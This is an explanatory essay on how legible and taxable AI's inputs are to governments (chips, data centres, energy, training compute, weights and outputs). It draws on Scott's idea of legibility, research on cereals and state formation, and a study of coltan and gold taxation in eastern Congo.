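# Which AI inputs states can monitor and control: chips, data centres, energy, weights and outputs

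## Legibility and the stages of AI production

The AI systems that governments now argue about are made by an industrial process. Companies buy specialised chips, install them in data centres, supply them with electricity and data, and after weeks or months of computation produce a file of numbers that a computer can use to write, program or carry out other tasks. Governments want a say in who may do this, on what scale, for what uses and for whose profit. How much of a say they can have depends on law and politics, and also on which parts of the process officials can find, count, trace to someone and withhold. Some economic historians have explained the origin of states by asking the same thing about crops.

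Legibility means how easily an outside authority can find, measure and record a thing. The term comes from *Seeing Like a State* (1998), in which the Yale political scientist James C. Scott studied how governments came to know the people and land they ruled, and the disasters that followed when officials trusted that knowledge too much. Scott argued that before a state can vaccinate, conscript or tax anyone, it needs units that officials can identify, count, add up and monitor, such as citizens, fields, houses and trees. Someone who occasionally takes firewood from a forest needs no inventory of it, but the more a state wants to intervene, the more it has to know.

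In eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, the crown wanted to know how much revenue its woods could yield each year, so its foresters needed a way to estimate the timber in them. As Scott tells it, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants walking abreast through a sample plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree. They tagged every tree with the matching nail. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so subtracting the leftovers gave a count of trees by size, which the foresters scaled up to the whole forest. Mathematicians then worked out the volume of saleable timber in a standard tree of each size and put the results in tables, which a forester could use to estimate growth and revenue without leaving the office.

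The tables left out fodder, medicinal bark and grazing, which mattered a great deal to villagers but earned the crown nothing. Officials later replanted the forests to fit the tables, with spruce or pine of the same age in straight rows. The first generation of trees grew very well, but the second grew poorly as the soil became depleted. Officials had gained an overview of the forest by ignoring most of what was in it, and measuring AI by a single number involves a similar trade-off.

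Appropriability is how easily an outsider can take a product away from the person who made it, which is different from how easily the outsider can see it. An AI model that anyone may download from a public website is easy to find but nearly impossible to take back.

### The production chain

Production starts in a chip factory, or fab, where machines print circuits onto discs of silicon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of fabs necessary for AI chips at fewer than twenty, owned by a few companies, of which Taiwan's TSMC is the best known. The chips are then installed in servers. Nvidia's own server for the H100, the chip analysts still use as a standard for comparison, holds eight of them, is 36 centimetres high and weighs about 130 kilograms. Nvidia designs the chips and sells them to cloud companies, server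 makers and AI developers.

A data centre is a building that houses servers, the network that connects them and the equipment that cools them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that private companies have outpaced governments and universities in building the largest AI supercomputers. A state that knows where a supercomputer is may still not know who uses it, since many operators rent theirs out over the internet. The owner of the building, the owner of the chips and the company training a model may be three firms in three countries. Electricity comes from the grid or from generators next to the site. If a utility supplies it, the utility meters consumption, so a company other than the AI developer has a record of how much electricity the site uses.

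A training run is the long calculation that produces a model from data. Physically, it consists only of thousands of chips running under the developer's direction, and when it ends the chips are used for something else. Real-time power readings typically can't be retrieved months later, as *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) points out, so many estimates multiply the manufacturer's maximum power rating by the chip-hours the developer reported.

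A training run produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. They are stored in a file on the developer's machines or a cloud company's. Some developers publish their weights, which lets anyone download a copy. These models are called open-weight.

Inference means running a finished model to produce answers or actions. The strongest models run mostly in data centres, on much the same hardware as training, but Scher and Thiergart note that a small model can run on a personal laptop. The outputs are text, images, program code, or actions such as sending a message or changing a file. Users receive them at once and can send them anywhere. Some outputs also become training data, because a developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice known as distillation.

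*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs to AI, and adds the skilled people all three require. Compute is the computing power used for AI, measured either as a stock of chips or as an amount of calculation done. Data consists of files, many of them copied from the public web and some bought from firms that pay workers to label examples. Algorithms include methods, which researchers often publish, and the code that implements them, which companies often keep secret. Skilled people are fairly easy to identify from payrolls, but they take their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

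These less tangible inputs change how capable a model a given number of chips can train. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. An inspector who knew exactly how many chips a company owned would still have to keep revising their estimate of what the company could train.

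### From FLOP to chips to megawatts

Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's use of computing power, the largest known run as of July 2026 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Suppose a developer wants to complete a run a fifth that size, 10^26 FLOP, in 90 days on H100 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and need 1.3 kilowatts, including servers and overheads.

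- Time: 90 days × 86,400 seconds a day = 7.776 × 10^6 seconds
- Work per chip: 4 × 10^14 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 3.11 × 10^21 FLOP
- Chips: 10^26 ÷ (3.11 × 10^21) ≈ 32,150
- Power: 32,150 × 1.3 kW ≈ 41,800 kW, or about 42 megawatts (MW)

The speed is plausible but a little high. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second in a number format common in training. According to a footnote in its datasheet, this assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip some of the arithmetic, and the figure without it is half as high, or about 990 trillion. The example's 4 × 10^14 is 40% of that. Chips lose the rest while waiting for data and for one another. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes 30% for a far larger hypothetical run. At that rate, the example would need about 43,000 chips and 56 MW.

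*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) uses an estimate that GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, which is an ordinary length for a training run. A developer could do the same training faster or more slowly by using more or fewer chips, since it takes about 2.9 million chip-days either way. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, which Epoch AI rates as equal to roughly 700,000 H100s, could finish in about four days if the chips stayed as efficient at that scale. A developer with 16,000 H100s could finish in about half a year. A rule about the size of a cluster therefore applies to the size of a training run only if it also covers the run's duration.

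The power figure needs the most care. An H100 alone draws up to 700 watts. Nvidia rates its eight-chip server at 10.2 kW at most, or 1.275 kW per chip, which is close to the example's figure, but servers seldom draw their rated maximum. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) metered an eight-H100 server while it trained an image classifier and a language model. The highest reading was about 8.4 kW, or 1.05 kW per chip, with the chips near full use. At that rate the example's servers would draw 34 MW.

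Cooling, by contrast, raises the estimate, because the server's rating excludes the building's power use. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page, which documents how the group fills gaps in its data, multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82 to include the rest of the computing equipment, then by 1.14 to include the building's overheads. That gives 1.45 kW per H100 and 47 MW for the site. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a set of published predictions about AI, starts from 1.3 kW per H100 with everything included. So 42 MW is a reasonable middle figure, though the site's true draw might be several megawatts higher or lower. Scher and Thiergart compare the power draw of 5,000 H100s, about 6 MW, to that of some 5,500 American homes. At that ratio, the example site draws as much power as about 38,000 homes, and it uses roughly 90 gigawatt-hours over the 90 days.

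All this assumes that the developer uses one kind of chip at one site. Distributed training, in which one organisation trains one model across several sites, would divide the 42 MW among them. Decentralised training, in which many independent parties train one model together over the internet, would spread it more widely.

Analysts add up different chip models by converting them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the performance of one H100. This unit serves the same purpose for computing as the standard tree did for timber. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* counts them as 2 million H100-equivalents.

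H100-equivalents do not convert neatly into electricity. OpenAI reported a fleet of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* translates into 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kW each. The figure for New Carlisle, which has 1.1 gigawatts of capacity, is closer to 1.6 kW. An official who knew a site's power capacity but not which chips it held could misjudge its compute by about 40%.

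The product of training is a set of weights, also called parameters. Llama 4 Behemoth, which Epoch AI describes as the largest model whose training details it knows, has 2 trillion of them. At one byte each, they fill 2 terabytes. Each of Nvidia's eight-chip servers has eight data drives of 3.84 terabytes, so the whole model would fit on one drive. At two bytes per weight, it would be slightly too large. The drive fits in a coat pocket, whereas the roughly 4,000 servers in the example weigh more than 500 tonnes.

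### Knowing, limiting and taxing

A government may want to monitor AI production, limit it, or take a share of the proceeds, and an input that is useful for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

Officials need measurements they can trust, but they don't have to make them themselves. Tax authorities get much of what they know from third-party reports, in which a supplier, bank or employer provides information about someone else's activity. In the example, a chip seller could report 32,000 chips, a utility 42 MW and a cloud company 2.9 million chip-days, but none of them would know what the model could do. The state would have to ask the developer. Scott returned to the themes of the book in a 2010 Cato Unbound essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above*, where he wrote that an outsider who depends on such a "local tracker" is liable to be manipulated by one.

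To limit something, officials must be able to stop it early enough to matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, can refuse a licence before chips leave the country. Location verification, which checks where a chip is after it has been sold, is an attempt to keep some control later. Legislators can also set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a law imposes duties. A threshold is harder for regulators to apply than an export ban, because customs officers can count crates, while the amount of compute used in training can be known only from the developer's records or an estimate. Sastry and colleagues distinguish three things that control of compute makes possible, namely visibility, allocation and enforcement, and do not include taxation. Visibility means knowing what is happening, while allocation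 and enforcement are largely ways of limiting or steering it.

A tax can work from rough figures gathered after the event, but it needs an amount that recurs every year and someone who owes the money. It also gives officials a stake in how an industry is organised. Scott thought that colonial governments in Southeast Asia favoured plantations over smallholders, who could usually undersell them, in large part because plantations were easier to tax and supervise. In AI, electricity is the easiest thing to meter, but taxing it might raise little. In the example, a levy of one cent per kilowatt-hour on 90 gigawatt-hours would raise about $900,000, while the chips represent about $1.6 billion at $50,000 per H100-equivalent, AI 2027's starting figure for the total cost of ownership. To collect a serious share, a treasury would have to tax the chips themselves or what customers pay for the outputs,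 and those require different records.

The sections that follow take the evidence one kind at a time, beginning with historical data on what states have managed to tax.

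## What history shows about crops, minerals and taxation

For a long time, the standard explanation of the first states was that farming produced a food surplus, which supported rulers, soldiers and scribes who grew nothing. Adam Smith and Friedrich Engels held versions of this view, and Jared Diamond repeated it in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), calling food surpluses "a prerequisite" for centralised and stratified societies. If this explanation were right, states should have appeared wherever land was most productive.

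People in New Guinea began farming at about the same time as the Egyptians, growing bananas, taro and yams, but never built a state. When the sweet potato arrived from America in the seventeenth century, harvests and population rose substantially and highlanders slaughtered more pigs at their festivals, yet they went on living in small groups that were often at war. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) argues from this and similar cases that whether a state forms depends on which crop people grow, because some crops are much easier to take than others.

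Farmers have to harvest wheat, rice or maize within a short period and then store it to feed themselves until the next harvest. Dry grain keeps well and contains a lot of energy for its weight. A tax collector who arrives after the harvest finds a year's food in one place and can cart part of it to a distant capital. Families can leave cassava, a starchy root, in the ground and dig it up at any time of year, but it rots soon afterwards. Roots and tubers are also about 70% water, so they are heavy for the nourishment they contain. A collector could make villagers dig up a cartload, but it might rot on the way to the capital.

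Taxation can create a food surplus where none existed. Suppose every family grows just enough grain to live on, and someone begins taking a tenth of it. The population shrinks, but the remaining farmers have more land each and produce more per head. Eventually the population settles at a level where farmers grow more than they eat and the elite takes the difference. Higher yields alone would not create a surplus if, as Malthus thought, population grows until it has absorbed any extra food. Mayshar and colleagues point out that hunter-gatherers also became more productive over thousands of years, and seem to have become more numerous without developing complex hierarchies.

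### Farmers, bandits and rulers

In their formal model, farmers divide their land between tubers, which nobody can take from them, and cereals, which bandits can loot and rulers can tax. Without a state, foragers turn to banditry until the average bandit earns no more than a forager. With a state, a ruler who wants as much revenue as possible announces a tax rate, sticks to it, hires collectors and keeps the bandits out. Keeping bandits out has a fixed cost, so a state can exist only where taxes cover that cost.

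The farmer's freedom to switch crops limits the tax. If a plot yields ten sacks' worth of food under grain or eight under tubers, the farmer will give up as much as two sacks in tax before abandoning grain. On richer land where either crop yields twenty, the ruler can collect nothing because the farmer can switch to tubers without loss. The model therefore predicts states where cereals yield much more than tubers, however rich or poor the land is overall.

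Farmers in the model are better off under this selfish ruler than under no ruler. A bandit takes whatever they can find, whereas a ruler who commits to a moderate tax rate makes it worthwhile to plant the more productive crop. The ruler also stops hiring tax collectors once another one would cost more than they would collect, so fewer people live off the farmers than under anarchy.

### Four sets of data

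Mayshar and colleagues first tested this on the *Ethnographic Atlas*, in which the anthropologist George Murdock described 1,267 societies, most of them as they were between 1800 and 1950. He graded political organisation on a five-step scale: no authority above the local community, small chiefdoms, larger chiefdoms, states and large states. About a fifth of the societies did not farm. Of the rest, 65% relied mainly on cereals and 26% on roots and tubers.

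Societies that grew mainly cereals stood 0.71 steps higher on average. That proves little by itself, because a ruler who wants taxes may make people grow grain. The economists therefore used crop differences due to climate, which no ruler could have caused. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates how much of each crop a hectare could yield with only rainfall and simple methods. The economists converted these yields to calories for each society's land and subtracted the yield of the best root or tuber from that of the best cereal. Cereals yield more on about 99% of the map, but the margin varies widely.

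The estimate has two stages, each with further control variables:

1. Predicted cereals = β₁ × cereal advantage + β₂ × land productivity
2. Hierarchy = α₁ × predicted cereals + α₂ × land productivity

The first stage predicts from the land whether a society grows mainly cereals. The second relates hierarchy to that prediction, rather than to what people actually planted, and to land productivity. Land productivity is the most calories a hectare could yield. Its coefficient, α₂, tests the older theory, and the coefficient on predicted cereal growing, α₁, tests the new one.

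A one-standard-deviation increase in the cereal advantage made a society about 20 percentage points more likely to rely on cereals. Growing cereals raised hierarchy by 1.17 steps, a little more than the one step from a large chiefdom to a state, or by 1.06 steps with land productivity and continent held constant. The estimate for land productivity was −0.04 steps per standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.21 to 0.13, so richer land might have had a small effect, but not one close to a whole step.

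This method works only if the relative yields of the two crops affect politics solely through the choice of crop. Tubers do best in the tropics, where disease may also have shaped institutions. The other three datasets partly address this problem.

One of them scores the territory of 159 modern countries every half-century, from 0 for no authority above the tribe to 1 for a government above tribal level. In AD 450, the average score was 0.38, and places that had wild relatives of cereals but none of roots or tubers scored about 0.5 higher than places with neither. The same data cover the Columbian Exchange, when crops crossed the Atlantic after 1492. Before then, maize was the only major cereal in the Americas, and the Old World had yams but no potatoes, sweet potatoes or cassava. The exchange changed which crops did best in each country but not the country's terrain. Between 1000 and 1950,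 a one-standard-deviation increase in the cereal advantage raised a country's score by 0.27, and land productivity again had no significant effect.

The timing is awkward because most of the change in hierarchy came in the sixteenth century, but Mayshar and colleagues date the adoption of American crops in Europe and Africa to the seventeenth. Colonisation was also under way. The estimate falls by about a third when they exclude places under colonial rule, though it remains significant. Excluding the years from 1500 to 1750 does not change the main result.

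For earlier periods, the economists used archaeological evidence and divided the world's land into one-degree squares. By AD 400, 21% of the squares with wild cereals and no wild tubers had a city, compared with 1.3% of the rest. In the last dataset, of radiocarbon-dated sites, the arrival of agriculture made a square with only wild cereals 14 percentage points more likely to contain a site, but had no detectable effect where wild tubers grew.

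### What the replication found

Cook, Duprey and two other economists (2023) re-examined the results from the *Atlas* at an event in Ottawa for replicating published studies. Their paper, *The Origin of the State*, has the same title as the original. Using the same data and code, they reproduced the main estimates almost exactly. They then varied choices that another researcher might reasonably have made differently. The table gives their estimates of the effect of growing cereals, with land productivity and continent held constant.

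| Version of the test | Effect of cereals, in steps of hierarchy | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.06 | At the 10% level |
| Most extreme 3% of cereal advantages capped | 0.63 | No |
| Societies with no recorded crop removed | 1.00 | At the 10% level |
| Societies the original excluded because of their land added | 1.18 | At the 5% level |
| Five climate zones added as controls | 0.42 | No |

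The climate result is the most damaging because the method's weak point is that cereals' advantage over tubers depends partly on climate. When Cook and colleagues controlled for climate zones and let a statistical procedure choose the other controls, the effect of cereals disappeared, and land productivity had a small positive effect, significant only at the 10% level. The effects of cereals' advantage and land productivity are hard to separate anyway, since the correlation between the two measures is nearly 0.8.

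The replication also weakens a secondary claim that farming without cereals leaves a society no more hierarchical than foraging does. Among farming societies, those that depended more on farming had more levels of authority, whether they grew grain or tubers.

Another doubt concerns Murdock's scale. The original analysis treats its five steps as equal, so moving from a village to a small chiefdom counts as much as moving from a large chiefdom to a state. Cook and colleagues tested each boundary separately. They found that growing cereals made a society 41 percentage points more likely to be above the level of a small chiefdom, but had no clear effect on whether it had chiefs at all. This fits a theory about states better than one about hierarchy in general. The scale also measures levels of authority, not taxation, and a chief may have several subordinates without collecting much from anyone.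 Mayshar and colleagues did find heavier taxation among cereal growers, but they had tax data for only 56 societies.

The replicators examined only one of the four datasets. The link between cereals and states appears in all four, so it is probably real, but the size of the crop's own effect is far less certain than the published estimates suggest.

### Crops that collectors could not take

Scott noticed the same pattern without statistical analysis. In *Against the Grain* (2017), he observed that virtually all classical states depended on grain and that the historical record contains "no cassava states", nor any built on yams, taro or breadfruit. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), he had argued that states in Southeast Asia arose in river valleys where farmers grew irrigated rice, and that hill peoples stayed out of reach by foraging, moving their fields and planting roots and tubers.

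During the Dutch wars of 1557 to 1609, farmers along the Spanish army's route resisted the potato until they realised that they could leave it in the ground and dig up only what they needed, according to the historian William McNeill, whom Mayshar and colleagues cite. Foraging parties took grain from barns but did not bother to dig. In present-day Malawi, many women, especially single women, prefer bitter and toxic kinds of cassava, which take much longer to prepare, because thieves are less likely to steal them.

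Unlike the regressions, these cases show people choosing crops with thieves or soldiers in mind. They also suggest that a population with a good alternative to grain can be hard to tax for a very long time. Mayshar and colleagues suspect this is one reason states in the tropics have remained weak, and call the abundance of such crops a possible "curse of plenty".

### States without grain, and states built on water

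One objection is that some states did not depend on grain. Venice, the Nabataeans and several African kingdoms lived mainly by taxing trade, and Mayshar and colleagues limit their claim to societies based on farming. Three societies in the *Atlas* appear as large states that relied on roots or tubers, but the economists dispute all three. The Incas froze and dried potatoes so that they would keep, although they also grew maize. In Ireland, tenants fed potatoes to pigs, which landlords could take. These last two examples are less of a problem for the theory than they seem, because people had turned a perishable crop into preserved food or livestock, but they do show that how easily a crop can be taken depends partly on what people do with it.

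Others think politics came first. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe a seventeenth-century leader of the Bushong, in the Congo, who promoted maize and turned a tribal society into a kingdom. The Lele, across the river, had the same environment but avoided cereals and had no king. Mayshar and colleagues count this as evidence for their view, since the kingdom and the grain arrived together. It supports Acemoglu and Robinson equally well, because the shared environment cannot explain why only one side took up maize. Perhaps the kingdom required both a taxable crop and a leader to promote it. The two-stage method guards against bias from rulers choosing crops, but it can reveal only an average effect across many societies.

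The regressions also don't establish why cereals led to states. Grain is easier to trade as well as to tax, so states may have grown partly because merchants wanted roads, courts and safe markets. Grain also has to be stored. Archaeologists have found a communal storage pit in the Jordan Valley from about 9000 BCE, before people there had domesticated grain, and someone presumably had to oversee it and share out its contents. A village might have gained leaders this way long before anyone taxed it.

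Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023), in *The Economic Origins of Government*, go further by questioning whether the first rulers were mainly after revenue. Their evidence comes from southern Iraq, where a river changed course in about 2850 BCE. Such shifts take only weeks, and farmers who had drawn water straight from the river now needed long canals, which required separate communities to work together. States should have formed where the river still ran if rulers settle where there is most to take, because dry fields yield no tax, but where the river had left if people set up governments to do what they cannot manage separately.

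Allen and colleagues divided the region into 1,374 five-kilometre squares and followed them through five archaeological periods from 3900 to 2700 BCE. Squares that lost the river became 14 percentage points more likely to belong to a state, compared with an average likelihood of 6%. They also became 12 points more likely to have a canal, and the nearest city was twice as likely to have left records of tribute. The economists conclude from 5,885 clay tablets that the early governments mostly settled disputes and coordinated work, which the heads of kin groups then carried out.

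This is good evidence that losing the river led states to form. It is weaker evidence about their rulers' motives, because the canals, states and tribute all appear within a single 200-year period, so a canal may have come before or after its ruler. Once dug, a canal also gave a ruler a means of control, since the fields beside it would die without water.

Mayshar, Moav and Zvika Neeman had already made a similar point in *Geography, Transparency and Institutions* (2017). They argued that local communities had built large irrigation works, which then made it easier for a central state to control and tax the farmers. The historian Karl Wittfogel had claimed that such works required a despotic state to build and run them. Their broader theory, which they applied to ancient Egypt and Mesopotamia, is that the more easily an elite can observe what farmers produce, the more it can take, and that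 this affects how large states grow, who holds power within them and who owns the land.

The cooperative and extractive accounts are therefore partly compatible. A government that farmers set up willingly still needs revenue, and in Iraq that revenue was tribute in kind. But the Iraqi evidence rules out the idea that an easily taxed product is enough to create a state.

### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

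Researchers studying ancient states have to infer what rulers wanted from crops and ruins. For *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) could ask people who had lived under armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. The central government had lost control of much of the area, and militias, foreign fighters and Congolese soldiers all collected illegal taxes there. The economist Mancur Olson called such groups "stationary bandits" because they settle in one place and tax it regularly, which gives them a reason to protect the people they tax.

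Miners in the region dig gold and coltan, an ore used in electronics. At average prices over the period, $1,000 worth of coltan weighed more than seven kilograms, while $1,000 worth of gold weighed about 57 grams. Porters carry coltan out of the mines in bags of up to 75 kilograms, walking ten hours on average, and planes then fly it out of the region. Gold, which people in the area call the "immaterial mineral", is easy to hide, because a miner may find only a few grams in a day and can swallow them if necessary.

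In 2000, demand linked to Sony's PlayStation 2 drove the price of coltan from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it collapsed at the end of the year. Gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors looked for a safe place to put their money. To find out how armed groups responded, ten surveyors reconstructed the yearly history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites. They spent a week in each village, interviewed households in private and checked the answers against those of local people they had trained as history specialists. Sánchez de la Sierra then compared places with and without each mineral as its price changed, using US prices because a militia at a Congolese mine could hardly influence them.

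When coltan became more valuable, armed groups set up at the mines, taxed the output as it left and provided protection. This happened mainly at mines near airports. The share of coltan municipalities that came under attack also rose, by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points for gold municipalities.

When gold became more valuable, armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent the earnings. They could not find the gold to tax it, so they sold permits to work in the mines, charged each adult a poll tax and taxed sales in the food market. These taxes required officials and records, and the groups set up tax administrations and courts. One militia that Sánchez de la Sierra describes controlled 108 villages in 2017 and took a census in each to collect a monthly poll tax from 38,480 adults. During the coltan boom, by contrast, groups could easily raise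 money at the mine, so they let their administrations in the coltan villages collapse.

Militias were also more common during the coltan boom and army units during the gold boom, although the growth of gold taxes remains after controlling for changes in who was in charge. The coltan boom lasted less than a year, while gold stayed expensive for several. A short boom gives armed groups little reason to set up a tax office, but its length alone would not explain why they dismantled offices they already had. The histories also rely on people's memories of events, some of which were more than a decade old when the surveyors asked about them.

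Even so, this is the strongest evidence in the literature that a product's physical form affects how people tax it. The region and period are the same, many of the armed groups are alike, and the minerals differ mainly in how easily a miner can hide them. When collectors could not seize a mineral, they taxed the village instead, and those taxes reached more people and needed more paperwork. This corrects a natural reading of the cereal theory, which is that people avoid taxation if nobody can seize what they produce.

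Making taxation impossible can leave the people who were taxed worse off. *On the Ends of the State*, a later study of the same region by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, looked at villages where an international military operation had permanently ended the armed groups' regular tax collection. The same groups came back and took what they wanted by force.

### What made a product taxable

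The products that rulers and armed groups taxed at the point of production were visible, measurable, storable and hard to move in secret. Grain was also seasonal. The table compares the four products.

| | Cereals | Cassava | Coltan | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to an outsider | Yes, in the field and the barn | Plants yes, roots no | Yes | Only if the miner shows it |
| Easy to measure | Yes, by volume or weight | Only after digging | Yes, by the bag | No, because miners hide it |
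| Storable | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seasonal | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hard to move in secret | Yes, in bulk | Yes, but it soon rots | Yes | No |

Grain has all five properties, so the cereal studies cannot show which of them matter most, but the evidence on minerals helps to separate them. Gold does not spoil and is worth far more by weight than any crop, yet armed groups could not tax it at the mine, so durability and high value are not enough to make a product taxable there. The same groups did tax coltan, which has no season, so a product can be taxed without having one.

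A harvest season probably makes crops easier to tax because farmers have to store food and collectors know when to come. Mayshar and colleagues note that some other foods also keep well but never supported a state, possibly because people could gather them all year round and did not need to store them. When a product is extracted every day, a collector needs something else to bring it together in one place. For coltan, that was the path from the mine to an airstrip.

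## The theoretical case for governing AI through compute

AI chips pass through a few chokepoints before they reach users. This is part of the reason Sastry and colleagues concluded in 2024 that compute is the easiest input to AI for governments to control. They credit T. Hwang (2018) as one of the first to see the importance of compute, but their paper became the standard version of the argument. Several of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and two of their co-authors, says it is healthy to be suspicious about this.

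The case for governing AI through compute starts from how much of it the leading models need. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, and grew 350 million-fold in thirteen years. Computing power per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so it grew less than a hundredfold over the same period. Developers made up most of the difference by spending more and building larger clusters, because models trained with more compute reliably performed better. Anyone who wanted a better model therefore had to build a larger cluster, which was harder to hide.

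Regulators usually deal with a product once it is on sale or in use. Sastry and colleagues expect them to do the same with AI, but doubt that this will be enough. Running one copy of a model may take only a few dozen chips, so a regulator could not find every copy, especially stolen ones. A single use can also cause disproportionate harm, for instance if someone uses a model to design a pathogen and shares the design. To prevent such harms, a government would have to act on a model's inputs before the model exists.

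### Four properties of compute

Compute is detectable because large-scale training takes thousands of chips, housed in buildings that can cover several football fields and need permits, cooling and a lot of power. An owner might hide such a site underground or inside another industrial plant, though nobody had shown that this could be done with an AI supercomputer when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A dataset or a piece of code fits on ordinary disks, so storing it leaves no comparable physical signs.

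Compute is excludable because a chip is a physical object that one person can have and another can't. While one customer is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it. By contrast, once someone publishes or steals data or algorithms, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Chips are excludable in that whoever holds one can shut out a user by disconnecting the network cable. But the holder is usually a company, so after the sale a government has to rely on the cloud company or the buyer to do what it asks.

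Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips, and each type of chip has a known speed, memory and rate of communication with other chips. Know-how is much harder to measure. Citation counts partly indicate how productive a scientist is, but they vary between fields and favour older researchers. Governments that respect civil liberties also have few ways to control what researchers work on, apart from visas and funding for education and research.

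Finally, very few companies make the hardware. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC relies on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, though Google's own AI chips now ship in the hundreds of thousands each quarter. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Concentration strengthens the other three properties because officials have only a few companies to watch. It also gives some governments far more power over compute than others.

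Sastry and colleagues rated each input as high, medium or low on the four properties. Compute rated high on all four, while data, algorithms and talent rated high on none. A trained model rated high only on concentration, because few companies can produce one. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and the single "medium" for data's excludability does not reflect the sharp difference between private and published datasets.

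### Compute beside cereals

Scott argues in *Against the Grain*, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), that grain is taxable because it is "visible, divisible, assessable, storable, transportable, and 'rationable'". Visible and assessable correspond closely to detectable and quantifiable. "Transportable" does not carry over to chips, because a ruler wanted to cart grain away, whereas a government that controls chips would prefer them to stay where they are.

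The table compares cereals with seven AI inputs and outputs. The AI entries are the theory's predictions, and evidence may overturn some of them.

| | Detectable | Quantifiable | Excludable | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cereals | Yes, in the field and the barn | Yes, by volume or weight | Yes, once stored | At harvest |
| Chips | Yes at the factory, less so after sale | Yes, by number and type | Yes before sale, then only through the holder | Yes, at the factory |
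| Data centres | Yes, if large | Roughly, by size and power | Yes, through permits and owners | Partly |
| Energy | Yes, if a utility supplies it | Yes, by meter | Yes, unless the site generates its own | Varies by place |
| Training compute | Only through records or estimates | Yes, in FLOP | Only by withholding chips | Yes, for the largest runs |
| Weights | Not while private | Size yes, ability no | Only until someone copies them | Only until release |
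| Outputs | To the user and the provider | Amount yes, effect no | Hardly, once sent | Only at large providers |
| Algorithms | Not while private | Poorly | Not after publication | Partly |

Chip factories gather chips in one place where officials can count them, as the harvest did with grain. If the predictions are right, governments have the most control at the factory, less once the chips are sold, and the least over weights and outputs, which are what affect other people.

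### Where the comparison with grain fails

Compute rules act on an input, whereas a grain tax took the product itself. Their closest match in the historical evidence is the permit that Congolese armed groups sold to gold miners. The groups couldn't see the gold, but they could see who went into the mine. Similarly, a government can't see what a model will be able to do, but it may be able to see who is assembling the chips to train one.

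A chip that slips past an export control keeps computing for years, whereas a tax collector who missed a hidden sack of grain lost only that sack. Computing can't be stored, so any hour a chip sits idle is lost, and records may be the only evidence an inspector can find of the hours it worked. A "compute tax" can therefore mean a tax on the stock of chips or a tax on the flow of computing, a distinction that Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, credits to the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. An official could assess the stock by visiting a building, but would need the operator's logs to assess the flow.

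Most AI developers rent chips over the internet, so they don't need to be near them. US export controls introduced in October 2022 stopped sales of advanced chips to Chinese organisations, but those organisations could still rent the same chips abroad. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued a year later, tried to close this gap by making cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

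The biggest difference is that rulers who taxed grain wanted farmers to grow more of it, while a government that restricts compute may want less of some kinds of AI. If it uses a tax to get less, it shrinks its own revenue. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that an AI tax that raises a lot of money probably won't slow AI down much. Some economists do consider AI taxes as a source of revenue. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, assess taxes on compute and on tokens, the small units of text by which many AI companies charge. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), they separate the services that people finally consume from the capital that produces them. A tax on those services would resemble a grain tax far more than a limit on chips does.

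Figures accurate enough for collecting a tax may also be too rough for enforcing a ban. A ruler who overlooks a tenth of the harvest loses about a tenth of the tax. But a regulator trying to prevent one dangerous training run can count 99% of the world's chips correctly and still fail if the run uses the other 1%.

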